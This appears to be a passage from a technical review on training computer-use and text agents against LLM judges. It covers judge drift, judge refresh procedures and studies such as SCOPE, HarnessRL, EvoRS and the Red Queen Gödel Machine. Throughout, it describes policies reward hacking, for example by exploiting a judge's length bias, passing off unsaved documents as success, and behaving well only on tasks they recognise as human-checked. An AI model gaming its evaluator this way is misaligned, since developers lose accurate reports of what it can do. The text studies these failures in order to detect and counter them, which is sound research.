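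In a desktop environment, mixing in human-written tasks could also reduce the reward for a trick. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 90% of real successes and every attempt that used the trick. Suppose 10% of training tasks are human-written and have trusted checks that always accept real success and reject the trick. The average reward is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 for a real success and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 for the trick. A small share of human-written tasks could therefore reverse the incentive, but only if the policy behaves the same way on both kinds of task. If it can distinguish them, it can complete the human-written tasks without the trick and keep using the trick on the others.

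### SPICE: documents instead of human-written tasks

Human-written material can limit a proposer's drift even if it contains no tasks. In Liu, Jin and colleagues' *SPICE* (2025), the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The policy must answer without seeing the document. The proposer's reward is highest when the policy is right half the time.

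The four-billion-parameter model's average rose from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero. In a comparison of training curves, the system reached 43.9% with the documents and 40.7% without them. Mathematical texts helped most with mathematics and general texts with general reasoning, much as the choice of examples affected the results in R-Few.

SPICE also used no human-written questions and did about as well as R-Few. It averaged 51.4 at the smaller size and 55.4 at the larger on the nine benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, although they copied these results from the SPICE paper instead of running SPICE themselves.

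Tests with saved versions of the proposer and policy also showed that both roles had changed. Later proposers wrote questions that were harder for a saved policy, whose pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. Later policies did better on a saved proposer's questions, raising the pass rate from 55% to 85%.

Software manuals could serve a similar purpose for computer use. SCALECUA's proposer already starts from documents about each environment. A proposer can check in a manual that Impress has a transparency setting, which helps prevent impossible tasks. The judge still needs evidence from the machine to tell whether the agent set the value to 50%.

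### How to divide a small supply of human tasks

Reviewing computer-use attempts by hand is slow because they are long. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test set for judges, contains 166 hours of people's screen recordings, with a median of 121 steps per item. Its annotators record two related tasks, so pairing one task's instruction with the other's recording creates a failed example without any extra recording. Comparing judges therefore takes less recording work, but an audit for drift still needs failures from the current policy.

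Assuming it takes five minutes to review an attempt, labelling 200 failures takes about 17 hours per checkpoint, or twice that if two people review each attempt. Scripts reduce this work on human-written tasks, but people have to label the whole sample when generated tasks have no trusted scripts.

Steering seems to need far fewer human-written tasks than auditing. Choi and colleagues saw gains with as few as 50 reference bugs, though larger sets helped more. In an audit, checking 50 failures at each checkpoint would give only a 29% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 10% to 20%. A team with a few hundred human-written desktop tasks should therefore probably use a few dozen for steering, a separate group for selection, and most of the tasks for audits.

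## Updating the judge as the agent changes

If an audit shows that the judge has started to accept more failures, developers can keep the judge and work around its errors, or they can update it. Retraining or revising the judge on the policy's recent behaviour is called a judge refresh.

A judge can pass its tests before training and still fail later, because the policy starts to produce attempts unlike those in the tests. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the failures in which the agent leaves a document unsaved, and 5% of all other failures. Before training, unsaved documents make up 5% of failures, so the judge's false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9%. A validation set with 200 failures contains about ten unsaved documents, too few to attract much attention. Training then favours the failures that the judge accepts. Once unsaved documents make up 60% of failures, the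 same judge's false positive rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%, even though the validation result was correct for the original mix of failures.

### A refresh, step by step

For a desktop agent, a refresh could go like this:

1. Save the current judge and sample the policy's recent attempts. Most of the sample should be accepted attempts, because they contain the false positives that training rewards. A smaller number of rejected attempts will reveal missed successes.
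2. Have a more trusted source label the sample. This could be a person, a checking script or a slower judge that opens the saved file.
3. Revise the judge. A prompted judge might get a new instruction to inspect the file before accepting. A trained judge needs the new labels mixed with old ones, so that it doesn't forget how to catch earlier errors.
4. Run the old and revised judges on the same stored attempts. These should include new errors that nobody used in the revision, errors from earlier rounds and enough real successes to show whether the revised judge has become too strict.
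5. If the revised judge does better, switch to it between policy updates.
6. Rescore or discard the stored data that depends on the old verdicts.

Switching judges in the middle of a group would corrupt the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts in a group leave the document unsaved. The old judge accepts the first four, and the new judge rejects the rest. GRPO then gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, although all eight failed in the same way.

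Old verdicts can also persist outside the training batch. A task filter may still store a 50% pass rate for a task that the policy almost never completes. In a system like SEAgent, the proposer may have recorded a skill as learned and moved on to tasks that require it.

Updating the judge also doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. If the policy truly succeeds in 2% of its attempts, even a perfectly corrected judge will reject every attempt in 85% of groups of eight, and those groups do nothing to discourage the bad habit. Developers may have to supply easier tasks for a while or return to an earlier checkpoint.

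Developers could also look for the judge's errors before the policy exploits them. REFORM does this for reward models by searching for responses that the model misjudges. A version for desktop agents might deliberately produce unsaved files and half-finished dialogs, then add the ones that the judge wrongly accepts to the judge's training data. The search could still miss errors that the policy later exploits.

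### When the judge labels its own training data

The second step is the most expensive. Having the judge supply the labels itself, perhaps by majority vote, would reduce that expense but reinforce any error the judge makes more than half the time. Suppose it accepts a certain kind of failure 80% of the time. If its votes are independent, a majority of five accepts that failure 94% of the time. A judge retrained to reproduce those labels also accepts it 94% of the time, and after another round of voting and retraining, more than 99%. Errors the judge makes less than half the time become rarer by the same process, so the judge would look more consistent even as it came to accept nearly all the failures it used to accept most of the time.

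A test that uses the judge's own labels would not expose this, because the judge would agree with them almost perfectly. Labels from another model help only where its errors differ from the judge's, and in the mathematics experiments several judges made many of the same errors. A human or model labeller also needs evidence that the judge lacked, such as the saved file.

### Why the scores are not comparable

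Suppose a policy's true success rate rises from 30% to 40% while the developers replace a lenient judge with a stricter one. The old judge accepted 90% of successful attempts and 50% of failed ones, so the first judged pass rate was 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 62%. The new judge accepts 85% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones, which gives 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 40%. The training curve drops by 22 points although the agent has improved. If the new judge also scores the saved attempts from the earlier policy with the same error rates, it accepts 32.5% of them, so the judged pass rate rises from 32.5% to 40%.

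Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied HarnessRL, a system that revises its scoring criteria while it trains a language model on open-ended questions. One question asked why cellulose filter paper suits analytical and clinical use. Between steps 130 and 260, the average reward for the model's answers fell from 100.0 to 32.8, while a separate judge's rating of their quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0. The researchers attribute the fall in reward to the changed criteria.

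### The case for a frozen judge

A frozen judge avoids these complications. Its verdicts on the same attempts stay comparable, stored data remains usable, and its errors can't feed back into its own training. However, the policy has the entire training run to find those errors.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen judge with a proposer that keeps training. The proposer, judge and policy all start from the same language model. The proposer reads a Wikipedia document and writes an open-ended task, such as a summary or a plan. The judge reads the same document and writes grading criteria. The policy answers without the document, using a search tool, and the judge grades the answer against those criteria.

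Starting from Qwen3-8B, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 43.1 after three rounds and to 44.8 after six. A different model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded these benchmarks, so the measured gains don't depend on the frozen judge's grading. Achieving them required two safeguards around the frozen judge.

The first safeguard is a penalty on long answers. Without it, the policy learned to exploit the judge's tendency to give longer answers higher scores, and shortened its reasoning to leave more room for the visible answer. The benchmark average fell to 32.8 in the third round, well below its starting value. The second safeguard is a check that each task is clear and based on its document. Without it, the proposer moved towards generic tasks that still earned medium scores, and the average fell to 37.4. Both weakened versions had performed about as well as the full system through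 the second round, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that neither safeguard mattered.

The penalty does not change the scores of answers up to 1,024 tokens long. It gradually reduces the scores of longer answers, to 5% of their original value at 2,048 tokens. At 1,536 tokens, the multiplier is 0.525, so an answer that meets every criterion scores lower than a short answer that meets 60% of them. The remedy is crude, and it worked because the researchers already knew about the bias.

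Kwan and colleagues varied the judge's size in a single round of training but did not test an updated judge. Grading with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the benchmark average by only 0.7 points. Having a 4-billion-parameter model write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points. Its criteria often left out facts from the document, so almost any answer on the topic could pass. If these results hold elsewhere, better criteria may improve a judge more than a larger grading model would.

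### New criteria for the same judge

HarnessRL follows this approach. Its judge, a frozen Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, answers yes or no for each criterion, and only the criteria and their weights change. The system first diagnoses what is wrong with a criterion:

- If no response meets it, the policy gets hints during training.
- If every response meets it, the system may select the task less often.
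- If it separates responses for a bad reason, such as length or flattery, the criterion itself needs revision.

A proposer, which here revises criteria rather than writing tasks, then writes the revision, and a separate critic tests it. The critic has the judge grade the same eight stored responses under the old and new criteria. It accepts the change only if the average score falls by at least 3.1 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than the average usually changes when the responses are regraded under unchanged criteria. A fall of more than 28 points counts as excessive. The revised criteria must also still distinguish between the responses, because otherwise they would give GRPO no training signal.

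The rule requires a lower score because a flawed criterion has been giving undeserved credit, but the score would also fall if the new criterion rejected good responses. The proposer, the critic and the judge all run on the same Gemma model, so separating their roles doesn't make their errors independent. Three people reviewed 200 accepted revisions and found, by majority vote, that 82.5% addressed the problem the system had diagnosed.

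Some of the original criteria serve as anchors. The system can't change their wording, and together they keep a fixed share of the total weight. If that share were 40%, for example, new criteria could never account for more than 60% of the positive score. Anchors limit how far the judge can drift, but they also preserve any flaw in the original wording.

As a check on the reward's quality, Claude Sonnet 5 compared pairs of responses without seeing the criteria. By the end of training, HarnessRL's revised reward put 48.9% of pairs in the same order as Claude, compared with 38.4% for fixed criteria. But it still gave 27.2% of pairs an order that Claude did not share, and scored the rest as ties.

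Most of the benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the critic and the memory of earlier revisions. The average score on five outside benchmarks fell from 49.8 to 44.1, almost the same as the 43.9 achieved with fixed criteria. Without the critic and memory, 22.3% of late revisions reversed a recent one, compared with 1.6% in the full system. Frequent revision apparently helps little unless something tests each change. The full system uses about 1.6 times the resources of ordinary GRPO per step.

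*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let more of the judge change. During training for writing and role-play, a language model reviewed recent responses and their scores every five steps. It could change the criteria, how a score is calculated, or how scores are combined. This matters when a criterion is right but has too little effect. For example, a response with invented statistics may keep a high score if evidence is only one of many criteria, but a separate penalty for unsupported claims would lower it.

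As in HarnessRL, the current and candidate judges score the same stored responses. The candidate replaces the current judge only if it corrects the targeted failure, preserves the rewards for sound responses and still distinguishes between answers to the same question.

An audit that hid the categories from the reviewing model found reward hacking in 7.7% of the untrained model's writing. The share was 13.8% after training with a fixed rubric and 6.5% after training with EvoRS. In role-play, the rates were 6.1% for the untrained model, 7.4% with the fixed rubric and 5.3% with EvoRS.

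### Replacing the judge at checkpoints

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a system that improves agents by editing their code and prompts, without training the underlying model. It searches for better judges at the same time. Between checkpoints, one frozen judge scores all the agents. At a checkpoint, the system compares that judge with its challengers on the anchor, a fixed set of items with trusted labels. The labels are human grades for mathematical proofs and real accept-or-reject decisions for scientific papers.

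The system ranks judges by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. If a judge has *S* right verdicts and *F* wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, which describes the accuracies consistent with that record. Nine right verdicts out of ten give about 0.64, while 80 out of 100 give about 0.73. A new judge therefore can't replace the current one after just a few lucky verdicts, and the current judge stays if the two tie.

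A new judge can score higher than the old one on the test and still be less accurate. If every estimate is within five points of the judge's true accuracy, the new judge could be up to ten points worse, which happens when the test overestimates its accuracy by five points and underestimates the old judge's by five. Repeated selection on the same labels also favours judges that happen to fit those labels.

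After replacing the judge, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents' outputs so the new judge can score them when the search returns to an agent. The interval between checkpoints doubles each time, so the total rescoring is at most twice the number of evaluations. When the system kept the old scores instead, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, and the replacements eventually stopped.

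In one run, a fixed reviewer judged scientific papers written by an agent. By the end of the run, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish better papers from worse ones.

The system can also collect the outputs that a replaced judge accepted and reward later judges for rejecting them. Iacob and colleagues used this method to counter reviewers that accepted AI-written papers more often than human-written ones. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of AI-written ones. But the method treats every accepted output as an error, even if it deserved acceptance. On desktop tasks, it would teach the new judge to reject real successes along with attempts that left documents unsaved, so someone would have to label the attempts first.

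### Which comparisons used independent ground truth

HarnessRL and the Red Queen Gödel Machine both compared updated judging with fixed judging, using references outside the loop to measure the results. EvoRS made a similar comparison but used three other language models to score the results. The table's HarnessRL results are for the four-billion-parameter model and the version that changes only the criteria.

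| What the researchers measured | Reference | Fixed judging | Updated judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessRL: medical exam questions | Answer key | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| HarnessRL: graduate science questions | Answer key | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| HarnessRL: following instructions | Programmed checks | 32.7% | 35.2% |
| Red Queen: grades for 548 proofs | Human grades | 56.0% and 65.7% (two controls) | 58.8%; 67.3% when also rewarded for rejecting old acceptances |
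| Red Queen: verdicts on 100 unseen papers | Real decisions | 88% | 84%; 80% when also rewarded for rejecting old acceptances |
| EvoRS: quality of role-play | Three model judges | 60.6 | 65.7 |

The HarnessRL results are the best evidence for updating the judge. They measure what the policy can do, using answers the judge did not help produce. The gains equal about six to ten questions per test, averaged over three runs. They may be slightly inflated because the reported scores come from each method's best checkpoint on the same tests, but all three are in the same direction.

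The Red Queen results measure the judges that each search produced, and they don't show a clear advantage for updating the judge. For proofs, the 95% intervals extend about ten points in each direction, so none of the four results clearly differs from the others. For papers, the best reviewer came from the search that kept its scoring judge frozen. An ablation with a different model found 78% accuracy for a fixed reviewer and 91% to 95% for replaced ones, but it measured accuracy on the same labels that the system used to choose the replacements.

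In the system's main result, its agent solved 23 of 28 unseen programming tasks, compared with 21 for an agent from a search without a learned code reviewer. Tests determined success, but the comparison shows the effect of adding a reviewer, not of updating one.

In the EvoRS comparison, the fixed judge was the final version from an earlier run, used from the first step of a new one. The new policy scored 60.6, slightly below the untrained model's 60.9, so this judge worked poorly over a whole run. It may have suited the failures of a late policy better than those of an early one, or the new policy may simply have had longer to learn the judge's weaknesses. The same test in writing gave a much smaller difference, 56.3 against 57.0.

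### Refreshing a computer-use judge

None of these experiments trained an agent to operate software from screenshots, and Li and colleagues say EvoRS still needs testing with tools. WebRL trains its own reward model for web tasks, but training a judge on agents' attempts counts as a refresh only if developers repeat the training after the policy has changed. VeriCUA also used attempts and scripts to build a better judge, but once a policy trains against that judge, it too would need retraining to count as refreshed.

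It is at least as plausible that judges need refreshing for desktop tasks as for text tasks, since every judge in the VAGEN comparison was more lenient towards the stronger agent's failures. But desktop attempts are harder to rescore because their screenshots may not show everything a new judge needs, whereas a text answer does. Developers who want to rescore old attempts with a judge that inspects the machine need to keep the machine's final state from each attempt, including its files. If they saved only screenshots, they have to discard the old verdicts or run the attempts again.

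Human labeling time limits how often a team can refresh the judge. If each refresh needs as many labels as the 17-hour audit described earlier, ten refreshes would take about 170 hours. Reviewing every five steps, as EvoRS does, is practical only if scripts or a probing judge supply most of the labels. Instead of following a fixed schedule, the team could audit the judge on human-written tasks and refresh it when the FPR rises. The team would then need new attempts to test the revised judge, because the attempts that revealed the problem would already have been used to revise it.

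A fair comparison between a refreshed judge and a frozen one would also have to account for the human labels used in the refresh. These labels add new information, which might have helped the run with the frozen judge too if the policy had trained on them directly. Giving both runs the same labelled attempts and then measuring true success on held-out human tasks would show whether the refresh itself was worth the effort.
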